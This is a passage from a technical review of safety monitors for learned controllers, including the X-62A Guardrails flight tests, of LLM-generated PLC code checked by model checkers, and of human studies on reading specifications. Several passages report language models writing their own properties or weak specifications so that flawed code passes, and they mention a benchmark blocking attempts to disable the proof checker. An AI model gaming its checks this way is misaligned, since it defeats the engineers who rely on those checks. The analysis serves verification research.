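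The table also shows that a shield restricts the main controller less than a Simplex monitor that ignores the actual command. Of the sixteen recoverable combinations, the monitor can leave the main controller in charge in only the six marked "any", because in the other ten some command would be fatal. In those ten, the shield intervenes only when the controller issues a fatal command.

Even the simplified model that Singletary and colleagues use for the X-62A has eight state variables, far too many for a table like this.

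### Guardrails on the X-62A

Singletary and colleagues avoid the table by predicting what would happen if a fixed backup manoeuvre began now. Their system, Guardrails, uses a level turn through 180 degrees. Let $x_\theta$ be the predicted state after $\theta$ seconds of the turn, $h$ a number that is negative when the aircraft breaks a limit, and $h_b$ a number that is negative until the turn is complete. Over a prediction of $T$ seconds, the system computes

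$h_I(x) = \min\{\,h_b(x_T),\ \min_{0 \le \theta \le T} h(x_\theta)\,\}.$

The state is recoverable if $h_I$ is zero or more, which means the aircraft stays within its limits throughout the turn and finishes it in time. $h_I$ is a barrier function like those in the previous section, but the computer evaluates it in flight.

Instead of switching, Guardrails mixes the two commands:

$\text{command} = (1-\lambda)\cdot\text{pilot} + \lambda\cdot\text{backup}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h_I)}.$

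With $\beta = 1$, the backup supplies about 5% of the command when $h_I$ is 3, 37% when $h_I$ is 1, and 100% when $h_I$ is 0. The pilot therefore loses authority gradually as the aircraft approaches a limit and regains it gradually as the aircraft moves away.

In September 2024 the team flew 14 test scenarios over five flights. A human pilot took the place of the unproved program and tried to break the limits. In one test, Guardrails kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to cross both. In another, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards forbidden airspace, but the aircraft kept flying alongside the boundary. A ten-minute test combined boundary, floor and load limits, and the pilot tried several times to break them without getting past the floor or the boundary.

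The load factor was less well controlled. Guardrails kept its own commands between 0.2 and 4 g, but the measured load went beyond the limits by fractions of a g. In the model, the aircraft follows a load command smoothly without overshooting, but the real aircraft overshoots slightly. Singletary and colleagues still count all 14 scenarios as successes. They suggest that a margin inside the limit or a better model of the controls would remove the overshoots.

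These are good results against a determined human opponent, but a learned agent may fly in ways that no test pilot would think to try. The 2024 collision-avoidance study did put a filter of this family around a neural network, in a simulation where the X-62A was heading for another aircraft and the filter had to supply the evasive manoeuvre.

### Weak points and remedies

Simplex requires proof of the monitor and the fallback instead of the learned program, and critics can fairly ask who supplies it, though both are smaller than the learned program and don't change every night. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* describes software that turns a proved model of the plant into a monitor, together with a proof that connects the monitor's observations to the original proof. The X-62A's safety trips are supported instead by some 25 years of use. Their last stage is a safety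 pilot, for whom no proof exists. At the closing speeds of the 2023 dogfights, a pilot who needs a second to react can be a fallback only for problems that take longer than that to develop.

The Guardrails proof also relies on a model that leaves out wind, and its backup turn assumes that the aircraft is not upside down. A dogfight agent could easily be flying upside down.

A faulty sensor can give the main controller and the monitor wrong data at the same time. Suppose the tank's level sensor sticks at 80. The learned rule keeps the drain closed, the monitor doesn't intervene because the reading is below 88, and the tank overflows. ASTM requires a separate component to check incoming data, partly by comparing measurements with known models of behaviour. This check would catch the fault at once if the drain were open, because the level would have to fall. But when the drain is closed, a tank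 with no inflow would also give a constant reading of 80, so the check passes. The monitor is therefore of little use without an independent measurement, such as one from a flow meter on the inlet.

Each change of controller can jolt the plant, and rapid switching between two controllers can make it behave in ways that neither would cause alone. ASTM tells designers to prevent both problems. A common remedy is to wait until the plant is well inside the limit before the backup returns control. Guardrails blends the commands for the same reason, but the aircraft still bounced gently up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, as authority shifted between pilot and backup. The team could have damped this motion by giving the backup more authority near the limit, but they wanted the pilot to keep some control there.

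The same choice determines how much of the main controller's skill goes unused. Guardrails began to intervene well above the altitude floor, and the manoeuvres that win a dogfight may be close to the limits. A fallback that can recover more sharply helps, because it makes more states recoverable. Mitsch suggests including the safety margin in the reward during training, so that the agent learns to avoid triggering the monitor. Shield AI, one of the ACE developers, did something similar by building into training a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance from the opponent. The company's *Autonomy for the World* reports that precision and safety improved immediately.

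Even a better monitor can't enforce a limit that nobody specified. In some of the Guardrails tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly while the system enforced its assigned limits, because those limits did not include speed and the model did not track it. Singletary and colleagues propose adding limits on the pitch angle and the angle at which the wings meet the air. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) looks for such omissions before flight by applying a systematic hazard analysis to learned autopilots that fly in formation. This validation matters more in this arrangement than elsewhere because only the listed limits constrain the learned program.

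### What a takeover tells the pilot

After a safety trip, the pilot knows that the aircraft was close to a limit and that the agent is no longer flying, but even this takes a moment to register. Gray said that things "still look like they’re going bad initially" and then slowly get better, so the pilot has to wait and trust the recovery. A pilot who takes the controls too early could interfere with it.

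The pilot cannot tell from the trip why the agent flew there. The agent may have been exploiting the last bit of performance or have lost track of its opponent, or a sensor may have been faulty. Michie's supervisors, who could not tell a surprising move from a malfunction, would be physically safer in this cockpit but no better informed. They would also have to decide whether to switch the agent back on. Engineers can investigate later by rerunning the agent on the recorded situation and changing one input at a time, but this does not help the pilot during the flight.

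DARPA has studied how pilots trust such agents by recording pilots' physical responses in jet trainers while they manage a wider battle. The sensor readings can give clues to whether a pilot trusts the agent, but not to whether that trust is justified. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, compared flying with an agent to flying with a student, since an instructor doesn't always know what a student is thinking either. But an instructor can ask the student after landing and can expect to fly with the same student the next day, while engineers might replace the X-62A's agent overnight, after the pilot had learned its habits.

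## Factory control code written by language models

Language models write control programs in the languages factory engineers already use, so an engineer can read the result line by line, whereas nobody can follow the reasoning of the networks that flew the X-62A. The programs run on PLCs, the industrial computers that control conveyors, presses and robot cells. A program's text describes the commands but not the equipment that receives them, and several of the faults below arise from this omission.

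### How a PLC runs a program

A PLC repeats a fixed cycle called a scan, typically every 1 to 100 milliseconds. As Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) describe in *ESBMC-PLC+*, the PLC copies all the sensor readings into memory, runs the program once from top to bottom, sends the results to the motors and valves, handles communications, and starts again. The program uses the same readings for the whole scan, even if a sensor changes halfway through.

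Structured Text, one of the standard PLC languages, looks a little like Pascal. This invented fragment closes a gripper on a part and then raises the lift that carries the gripper:

```
CloseGripper := Start;
GripTimer(IN := CloseGripper, PT := T#500ms);
RaiseLift := GripTimer.Q;
```

The sign `:=` stores a value. The timer's output `Q` turns on once its input `IN` has been on for the preset time `PT`, here half a second. The PLC runs all three lines at every scan without pausing at the second, and the timer keeps its count from one scan to the next.

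Kim and colleagues describe a generated program with the same structure and the same fault. It commands the gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper needs 700 milliseconds, which may be well within its normal range, the lift leaves after 500 and the part stays behind. The commands come in the right order, so a reader who doesn't know how slow the gripper can be will find nothing wrong. The remedy is to replace the wait with a sensor that reports whether the gripper is holding the part:

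```
RaiseLift := CloseGripper AND PartHeld;
```

### What a model checker does with the code

To check the fragment, an engineer writes the property that whenever `RaiseLift` is on at the end of a scan, `PartHeld` is on too. The model checker treats the program as an endless loop and lets every sensor take any value at each scan. For the version with the timer, it finds a run in which `Start` stays on and `PartHeld` stays off for half a second, and then the lift rises. It prints this run, scan by scan, as a counterexample.

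The corrected version has no such run. Its last line makes the property true at the end of every scan, whatever happened earlier. The checker can therefore prove the property for any number of scans by simple induction, examining one scan from an arbitrary starting state.

Because the sensor values are unconstrained, the proof holds for every gripper, fast or slow, and needs no model of the plant. But a counterexample may describe something the equipment can't do, so the engineer has to judge whether it could happen. The check can also miss that a program is waiting for a signal the plant will never send, since the checker can always switch that signal on.

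CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has used a checker called PLCverif on its own control programs since 2019. A newer checker reads ladder diagrams, a graphical PLC language modelled on relay circuits. In *ESBMC-PLC* (2026), Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior ran it on 241 test programs. It proved 127 safe and found violations in 90, and all of these verdicts matched the benchmark's current answers. Most of the other 24 used features it doesn't support. The team had written 217 of the 241 programs themselves, and the tool accepted only 28% of 413 ladder programs from public GitHub projects.

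ESBMC-PLC can prove only properties that a single scan preserves. For example, two counters that count the same pulses up to the same limit always have matching outputs. But the induction starts from an arbitrary state, in which the counts may already differ, so it fails. PLCverif proved this property when paired with a checker that works out which states the program can reach. Timers cause a similar problem. ESBMC-PLC took 32 seconds to rule out a missed two-second deadline by stepping through 201 scans. When the team supplied extra facts about how a timer counts, the tool proved deadlines of up to 20 seconds in less than 0.2 seconds.

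One example is a stairwell-light program that comes with a commercial PLC board. An engineer might expect the light to be on only when the motion sensor or the manual switch is on. The checker refutes this in two scans, but the mistake is in the property, because a timer deliberately keeps the light on for 20 seconds after the last movement. The tool also warns about a fault in the program itself, which is that the push buttons can never turn on the light. When somebody presses one, the program turns the manual switch on, then reads the new value and turns it off again within the same scan. This is easy to miss in the diagram, even though the diagram is short.

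A verdict of "safe" can also be vacuous. An earlier version of the tool left timers out of its model of a traffic light, so the orange light was always off and every safety property about it held. The current version also checks whether the situation a property guards against can occur.

### From a request to checked code

Systems that generate PLC code put a language model in a loop with such tools:

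1. An engineer describes the task in ordinary language.
2. The language model drafts the program and, in some systems, the properties to check.
3. A compiler looks for errors in grammar, types and names, and the model corrects them.
4. A model checker searches for a run that breaks a property.
5. The model revises the program in response to the counterexample and returns to step 3, until the program passes or the budget runs out.

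In LLM4PLC (2024), a user guides this loop. *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* (Anjum, Arshad and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLM4PLC raised the share of programs that passed from 47% to 72% on a manufacturing testbed. Agents4PLC divides the work among several language-model agents and does not need a user. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) reports early results for Agents4PLC with GPT-4o on 23 tasks, with 68% verifiable code on the easy tasks and 42.3% on the medium ones. AutoPLC (2025) looks up similar past programs and the functions that a particular manufacturer's PLC offers, and uses only the compiler for debugging.

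*SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added test runs. The system loads the program into a running PLC environment, forces chosen sensor values and compares the outputs with what was requested. Any edit to the program invalidates all earlier passes, so the model can't fix one fault, introduce another and still submit the old test results.

One task involves part of a coking refinery, where a control value must go to 500 when flow is low and to 2,500 when the flow transmitter fails, with the failure taking priority. The programs from LLM4PLC and AutoPLC did not compile. Agents4PLC's program compiled, but its low-flow line came after its failure line and overwrote the result. SemaPLC's first draft also compiled, but used the same value for both cases. A test run with low flow gave 2,500 instead of 500, and the model then corrected the line.

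Tu and colleagues compared the four systems on 117 small tasks, using seven language models. They scored the programs with a model checker, which none of the systems could run on the scoring properties. SemaPLC passed 72.6% of tasks on average, Agents4PLC 63.9%, AutoPLC 62.4% and LLM4PLC 30.2%. A program passed if it satisfied at least 80% of a task's properties. Tasks had about five properties each, so a program could break one and still pass, which would be too lenient for a safety interlock. The checker also gave no result for any of the 174 properties of 32 programs that used the standard on-delay timer, the same kind used in the gripper fragment.

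The loop helped weaker models most. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 33 points and GPT-5.5's by 10, compared with the same model working without SemaPLC's tools and instructions. In 65 larger tasks, each program had to fit into an existing project and reproduce the outputs of a hidden reference program. SemaPLC averaged 52.2 out of 100 on these tasks, and the best rival averaged 31.4. With GPT-5.5, the lead was smaller, with scores of 65.4 and 63.6.

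### PLCWorld

None of these scores measures whether a part ends up where it should. In October 2026 Kim and colleagues published results from PLCWorld, which connects each generated program to a simulated plant. They based its 100 tasks on 2,201 project files and engineering documents from real factories. Half the tasks are about moving equipment and half are about handling parts. An easy task involves one basic function, such as pushing a product out of a pocket. A medium task links several functions of one job. In a hard task, independent jobs share equipment or space. The hard tasks about moving equipment have 128 inputs and outputs on average.

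Each task has several conditions, such as a slow gripper or a different starting position, making 473 combinations in all. The simulator scores success and safety separately, so a program that brings the plant to its goal in time and by a permitted route can still violate safety, for instance by moving an axis into space another machine occupies.

Four practitioners reviewed the tasks, and Kim and colleagues revised 18 of them in response. Hand-checked reference programs succeeded safely in all 473 cases, so every task is solvable. The simulator leaves out contact forces, and nobody has compared it with measurements from physical equipment.

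Six language models each wrote three programs per task, in one attempt, without tools or feedback. The table pools both halves of the benchmark for success and keeps them apart for safety:

| Model | Success, easy | Success, medium | Success, hard | Violations, hard motion tasks | Violations, hard handling tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 84.1% | 24.5% | 65% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.9% | 68.7% | 19.2% | 63% | 55% |
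| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.5% | 82.6% | 13.7% | 75% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.1% | 71.7% | 3.1% | 73% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.5% | 50.8% | 1.2% | 50% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 0.5% | 0% | 38% | 57% |

GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 83.96% on easy cases to 24.51% on hard ones. When Kim and colleagues doubled the final deadline, its overall success rate rose by only 1.3 points, so slowness explains little of the drop. GPT-4o's low violation rate on hard motion tasks doesn't show that it performed well, because the rate counts only programs that ran, and most of its programs never did.

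The figures are a poor guide to the best that AI could do by October 2026, because stronger models than these six existed by then and an engineer would normally let a model test and revise its work. The figures are better evidence of where generated programs go wrong, which is in coordinating several jobs at once.

Kim and colleagues also adapted the four generate-and-check systems to the benchmark, all using GPT-5.5:

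| System | What its final check covers | Programs that passed, of 100 | Success, easy | Success, medium | Success, hard | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no check | | | 80% | 80% | 27% | 19% |
| LLM4PLC | a plan of the program, by model checker | 1 | 81% | 81% | 17% | 19% |
| Agents4PLC | the program, by model checker | 11 | 78% | 75% | 12% | 18% |
| AutoPLC | the program, by compiler | 94 | 89% | 81% | 26% | 16% |
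| SemaPLC | the program, by compiler and test runs | 89 | 82% | 80% | 11% | 19% |

No system consistently improved on direct generation. AutoPLC's overall success was 1.9 points higher and the other three systems' was lower, but all these differences are within the margin of error. SemaPLC's advantage in its own developers' tests doesn't contradict these results, since it was small with GPT-5.5 and those tests had no simulated plant.

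The result is weaker evidence against model checking than it may look, because the checking rarely finished. Formal verification timed out for 63 of LLM4PLC's programs and 69 of Agents4PLC's. In addition, LLM4PLC's model checker examined a plan written by the language model, so an accepted plan proves nothing about the final code.

Where Agents4PLC's checker did finish, its verdict did not distinguish programs that worked from those that didn't. The 11 programs that satisfied their properties succeeded in 37 of 40 cases, and another 14 that ended with a property still violated succeeded in 49 of 53, about 92% for each group. Neither group broke a safety constraint. The comparison is rough because the groups had different tasks, but it suggests that many of the properties had little to do with whether the plant worked.

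### When the check repeats the mistake

One program that passed Agents4PLC's check failed in all three conditions. The task, one of the easy ones, is to release a part from a gripper onto a receiver. Sensor X22 turns on when the receiver has received the part. The language model's program instead treats X22 as a signal that the receiver is ready, and waits for it before opening the gripper. X22 can't turn on until the gripper opens, so the gripper stayed shut for the full 1,600 scans each time.

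The language model had also written the properties, with the same misreading. One of them requires X22 to be on whenever the program commands the gripper to open, and the program satisfies it. The model checker had no model of the plant and let X22 take any value, so it could not detect that the signal would never come. A property such as "the gripper can open" would not have helped, because the checker could have set X22 to on.

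An "eventually" requirement, that the gripper always opens in the end, would have revealed more. The checker would have returned a run in which X22 stays off forever. This is exactly what happens in normal operation, but an engineer might dismiss it as a broken sensor. To tell the difference, somebody has to know what turns X22 on, which is in the description of the equipment. PLCWorld exposed the fault because its developers had built the simulated receiver from that description rather than from the program.

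People write faulty properties too. In *ESBMC-PLC+*, Dantas and colleagues check a handwritten program that runs motor A for a set time, then stops it and starts motor B. The checker proved one property, that the motors never run together. It refuted another, that B never runs while A is off, in 118 milliseconds, and they call the result a real safety defect. But together the two properties forbid B from ever running. The reported defect is the state the program is meant to reach, and the extra condition they suggest as a repair does not remove it. They say the properties are meant to prevent B from running before A has completed its start-up, but neither property expresses this requirement about what happened earlier.

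Such errors are common even in the tasks that researchers use for scoring. PLC engineers and later reviewers revised 53 of the 117 small tasks that Tu and colleagues took from Agents4PLC. The faults included wrong constants, properties that contradicted each other and properties that no program could fail.

Someone who did not write the program should therefore write the specification, working from the equipment rather than the code. If one language model writes both, a pass shows only that the two agree, and they may share a mistake. Using a second language model to write the properties gives some independence, but that model may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way as the first. A plant simulator is an independent check only if its developers understood the plant, and it can miss hazards that they left out. For the X22 program, a technician could have found the fault in a minute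 by comparing one line of the properties with one line of the sensor list.

### Programs generated together with proofs

Outside factories, language models have become good at writing programs along with proofs that a computer can check. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof in Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny and Verus find much of the proof automatically, whereas in Lean the author normally has to guide it step by step. Counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

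Results have improved quickly. On DafnyBench, where the model is given a program and only has to supply hints for its proof, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for a single model in 2025. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.7% by repeatedly repairing failed proofs. On Verina, a benchmark in Lean, the company Harmonic announced 96.8% in 2025 (listed in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, 2026). *Vero* (2026) tested agents based on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 on whole software repositories. Unlike the 80% rule for PLC tasks, its scoring counts a repository only if the agent proves every specification, because an unproved one may mean that the code is wrong.

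In the vericoding benchmark, the model could not change the specification, and a script rejected attempts to switch off the proof checker. This prevents one way of cheating, but the specification itself can still be bad. Among the successful solutions that Bursuc and colleagues inspected by hand, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that the researchers' tools had translated poorly from another language.

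When the model also writes the specification, the proof certifies "whatever the model chose to state" (*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, 2026). In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reran a published method with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones didn't state what the result should be. Dafny had still proved other properties, such as that the programs would finish. Only 1.9% linked their proof to a separately written specification.

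Their own system requires that link, but it still lets errors through. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 can therefore be proved to meet the specification, even though it gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7. On two sets of problems in the language Rust, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully linked, proved programs failed hidden tests.

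Better proof-writing would help with PLC code, where checks often ran out of time. It would not have fixed the program that misread X22, because that program's proof was already correct. A specification for a gripper has to describe the part, the receiver and the sensors, and proving that the program meets the specification would not reveal an error in that description. Errors are easier to find in a specification for finding the largest number, which mentions only the list and the result and which anybody can compare with a few examples.

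### KUKA's account of using it

Industry has begun to use generated PLC code. Tu and colleagues, mainly from the appliance maker Midea and its robot subsidiary KUKA, have built SemaPLC into KUKA's engineering software. For internal use, it runs on DeepSeek models on the company's own computers to keep confidential plant designs in-house. The team says that a typical custom project takes about one person-month to program and debug, and that the average saving was 45%, according to reports from several internal projects.

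One engineer said that a customer had asked for all the PLC programs the day before a holiday, with on-site commissioning right after the holiday. The team had expected to work overtime but finished the code in a day. The code had not yet run at the customer's site when the engineer said this.

The 45% figure comes from the company that built the tool, has no comparison group, and covers only development time. A team could save time writing a program and lose some of it again on the factory floor. For Tu and colleagues, acceptance of a program depends on tests at the particular plant and on the engineers who commission it, but they do not report how many faults were found there.

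Other developers are moving towards less supervision. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* describes Spec2Control, which turns written descriptions of a process into graphical control programs and loads them onto a controller. The paper also warns that an uncontrolled command from a language model to a machine can damage equipment and stop production. *Trace2ST* (2026) uses Claude agents to reconstruct PLC programs from recordings of a controller's inputs and outputs, which could help a factory that has lost the original code. But such a program has the same gap as the autopilots induced from flight logs, because the recording doesn't show how the controller responds to an emergency stop if nobody pressed it.

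## Experiments on whether people can check rules and specifications

To catch an error like the misreading of sensor X22, a person has to read a specification and work out what it allows. Research papers often assume that people can do this because every symbol in a formal specification has an exact meaning. In *STL* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must "always" or "eventually" be true. They found 25 that claimed their specifications were interpretable. Three of the 25 cited social-science research in support, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

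### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues then tested 62 adults, some from a volunteer pool open to the general public and some from research groups in formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases. Each case paired a map of a simple capture-the-flag game with a specification for the blue team's robot, which had to fetch the flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red robots. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win.

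In an invented example, the specification requires the blue robot to be at the flag at some point in steps 1 to 10 and at home at some point in steps 11 to 20. Many routes satisfy this and win. But if a red robot stands between the flag and home, a route straight through it also satisfies the specification, and loses. The right answer is "invalid, because blue can lose". Adding "always stay off the squares near the red robot" would make the specification valid. If the specification also required the blue robot to stay in the left half of the map, and the flag was in the right half, the answer would be "invalid, because no plan is possible".

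The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols. Participants saw them as raw formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees. On average they got 13.6 of 30 right, or 45%. Random guessing among three answers would give about 33%, but half of the 60 cases in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

Participants preferred the English text, but presentation made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't have been the main problem. Participants were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it, which gives the wrong answer in the invented case.

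Participants more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28). But the 13 who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. The other 49 were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. Siu told MIT News (2023) that researchers had confused having a precise meaning with being interpretable to people.

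### Making people show their work

A year later, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also from Lincoln Laboratory, tried in *STL* to improve these results with active learning, in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. They recruited 55 people for a similar game with longer specifications (43 to 97 symbols) and only two possible answers, valid or invalid.

In two of the three groups, participants had to draw example routes before answering. An answer of "valid" required three routes that satisfied the specification and won, while "invalid" required one that satisfied it and lost. In one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification.

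| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent but did not significantly improve their accuracy. The overall average was 65%, compared with 45% in 2023, but a random guess was more likely to be right in the 2024 experiment. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 100, the 2023 group scored about 18 and the 2024 group 30. This comparison still slightly overstates the 2024 result, because Hurley and colleagues left out eight people who had given up.

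One losing route was enough to prove a specification invalid, but three winning routes could not prove it valid, because a fourth might lose. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification. Yet when the specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that satisfied it. They understood the rules well enough to follow them but missed what else the rules allowed.

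One participant found a better method, which was to imagine that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A model checker similarly searches for a counterexample. Hurley and colleagues suggest that people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and compliance officers, might do better than experts in logic, and that software could show reviewers borderline cases automatically.

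The bias towards approval was less clear in the second experiment, where accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. But Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed another team's data on students and researchers who knew temporal logic. They also cite earlier work that found it in computer scientists reading Z, an older specification language.

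### Judging examples instead of formulas

Another approach is to have people judge examples instead of formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program shows the user example runs, and the user labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. After each label, the program discards every candidate formula that is inconsistent with it, so it can start with millions of candidates.

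Suppose the candidate specifications for the tank in the first section are "never reach 100" and "never reach 100, and always eventually be at least half full". A run in which the drain stays open and the tank stays less than half full satisfies only the first. Anyone who wants a working tank will label that run unacceptable, which leaves the second, better specification. The user does not have to imagine all the behaviours a formula allows, because the program picks a run that distinguishes the candidates.

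This depends on the user labelling correctly, because a single wrong label could eliminate the right formula. The program also can't generate questions about a hazard that none of its candidates describes. For example, if no candidate includes the acid's temperature, no two candidates will differ over it.

### Comprehension as a test score

Experiments on learned rules have been more encouraging than the Lincoln Laboratory results on specifications. They are based on three criteria for machine learning that Michie proposed in 1988. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches its rule to people, who then perform better than people who have studied only the data. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that the last criterion lets explanation be tested empirically.

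A learner that produced the rule "open the drain when the reading is 90 or more" would count as strong. To show that it is ultra-strong, a researcher would give some trainees the rule and others the month of logs, then ask both groups what to do at new readings. The trainees with the rule might well have every answer marked correct, yet overflow the tank if they acted on those answers. The criterion measures how well trainees learn the machine's rule, so someone must check separately whether the rule is safe.

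Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, made the criterion measurable by treating a program like a passage in a school comprehension test. People study it briefly and then answer questions about new cases without looking at it again. Their average accuracy is the program's comprehensibility. If $C_{\text{explained}}$ is the score of people who studied the machine's explanation and $C_{\text{alone}}$ the score of people who studied only examples, the effect of the explanation is

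$E = C_{\text{explained}} - C_{\text{alone}}.$

Comprehensibility is a stricter test than readability. A program is readable if a person can follow it from input to action with the text in front of them, and comprehensible if, after studying it, they can predict what it will do in new situations.

One of their sample programs defines a relation `p` using another relation, `p1`, which links a father or mother to their child. `p` links two people if `p1` links the first to a third person and that person to the second. If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, then `p` holds between John and Harry. `p` means "grandparent", which would have been obvious if the program had used that name. In the first of two experiments, comprehension depended on both the program's complexity and whether it contained such anonymous names. Shapiro's chess master had supplied meaningful names for the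 same kind of intermediate concept.

In the other experiment, participants could not work out a relation from examples alone, but applied it correctly once they had the definition that the learning program Metagol produced. It seems that people can easily understand some relations that they struggle to discover. This is good evidence that induced rules help people, but the task was to classify relations, whereas a control program makes a sequence of decisions.

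### When an explanation makes people worse

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) moved on to sequences of decisions. Their Island Game is a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns to occupy cells, and win by holding three cells on one island or three with the same resource. A program learned rules for winning, which the researchers turned into text and pictures.

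For a win in two moves, the rule amounts to "make a move that gives you two pairs and your opponent none", where a pair is two marks in a line whose third cell is empty. The opponent can block only one pair, so the player wins with the other. A player can check this rule by counting pairs. For a win in three moves, the player also has to imagine the opponent's reply and then apply the two-move rule to the resulting position.

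People given rules that were short and easy to carry out did significantly better than people who learned by themselves, while people given rules that were longer or harder to carry out did significantly worse. Ai and colleagues call the limits on helpful rules a cognitive window, which bounds the length of the rule and how much a person must keep in mind while applying it. These bounds resemble the storage and calculation of Michie's human window, but test scores now support them. The harmful rules required too much search and lacked shortcuts such as counting pairs.

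Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) report in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* that people understood more when they were taught concepts in order of increasing complexity, and that some rediscovered the strategy of dividing a problem into smaller ones.

Format can also matter, despite the Lincoln Laboratory result. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2011 experiment in which people used decision tables more accurately, faster and more confidently than the other formats tested. Sammut and Michie had chosen such a table for their satellite. In a 2016 experiment, people understood independent rules better than an ordered list, in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. The unreachable "conservative" branch in the steel-rolling program shows how order can mislead a reader. Both experiments tested whether people could tell what a set of rules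 does in a given case. Siu and colleagues tested whether people could tell what a specification permits across all cases, which readers have to work out for themselves whatever the layout.

### Explanations written by language models

The explanations in these experiments came from templates that researchers wrote by hand for each task. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate this step. Their task was close to an operator's work. A circuit has one faulty gate, and the participant must choose the test that will locate it fastest, ideally by halving the number of possible locations. A program learned the strategy, and language models explained it in plain English.

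The researchers recruited 150 people online and analysed the results of 144. Some learned by themselves, some received the generated explanations, and some received short ones written by an expert. All then chose tests for new circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. Neither kind of explanation made a significant difference to performance in any of the three tasks.

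In a further exploratory analysis, Ai and colleagues found that the short expert explanations helped people who had done well on their first trial, at least on circuits. The generated explanations did not help this group, although language models acting as judges had rated them above hand-written templates, including templates that had successfully taught people in earlier experiments. The judges favoured detail and structure, whereas the expert's text gave only the rule for choosing a test.

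DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations. Much stronger models now exist, and a newer one might well write shorter, more useful explanations. But a developer would still have to test them on people, because the automatic ratings in this trial did not predict what people learned.

### Fifty people and a tree for Ms. Pac-Man

Researchers rarely test extracted decision trees on people. One exception is *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), which tested 50 people on a tree that imitates a network playing Ms. Pac-Man. Given the tree and its input values, participants had to find the tree's output action in four situations. They then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. Qian and colleagues conclude that their method preserves human comprehension and trust.

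The evidence for this is weak. Participants followed the tree while looking at it, so the task tested whether they could read it, not whether they could predict its play afterwards. No comparison group used a different format or the original network. The results appear as charts of answers, times and ratings, and the text doesn't state an overall accuracy.

The questions also don't fit the published tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, whereas the tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Values of that size match the tree in Qian and Zhao's earlier paper, so participants may have used an older version. As in the earlier paper, the features have no meaning a person could name, which Qian and colleagues acknowledge.

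### Air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden

MAHALO, a European research project, ran simulations with 34 professional air traffic controllers, who had 19 years of experience on average. Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed data from 32 of them in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. In each run, two aircraft at the same altitude were heading for each other, and the system proposed a turn for one of them. The controller could accept the turn or change it, and in Sweden could also reject it.

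The researchers varied where the solution came from. It matched either the controller's own habits, as recorded in 36 conflicts several weeks earlier, or the habits of the whole group, or it came from a reinforcement learning program that minimised detours and ignored controllers' preferences. They also varied how much the system revealed. At the lowest level, it drew a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the highest added text that explained the solution and stated the separation it aimed for.

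The level of transparency had no significant overall effect on any of the seven measures, which included acceptance, agreement, workload and response time. Acceptance tended to be lower when controllers had more information. With only 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden, a modest effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

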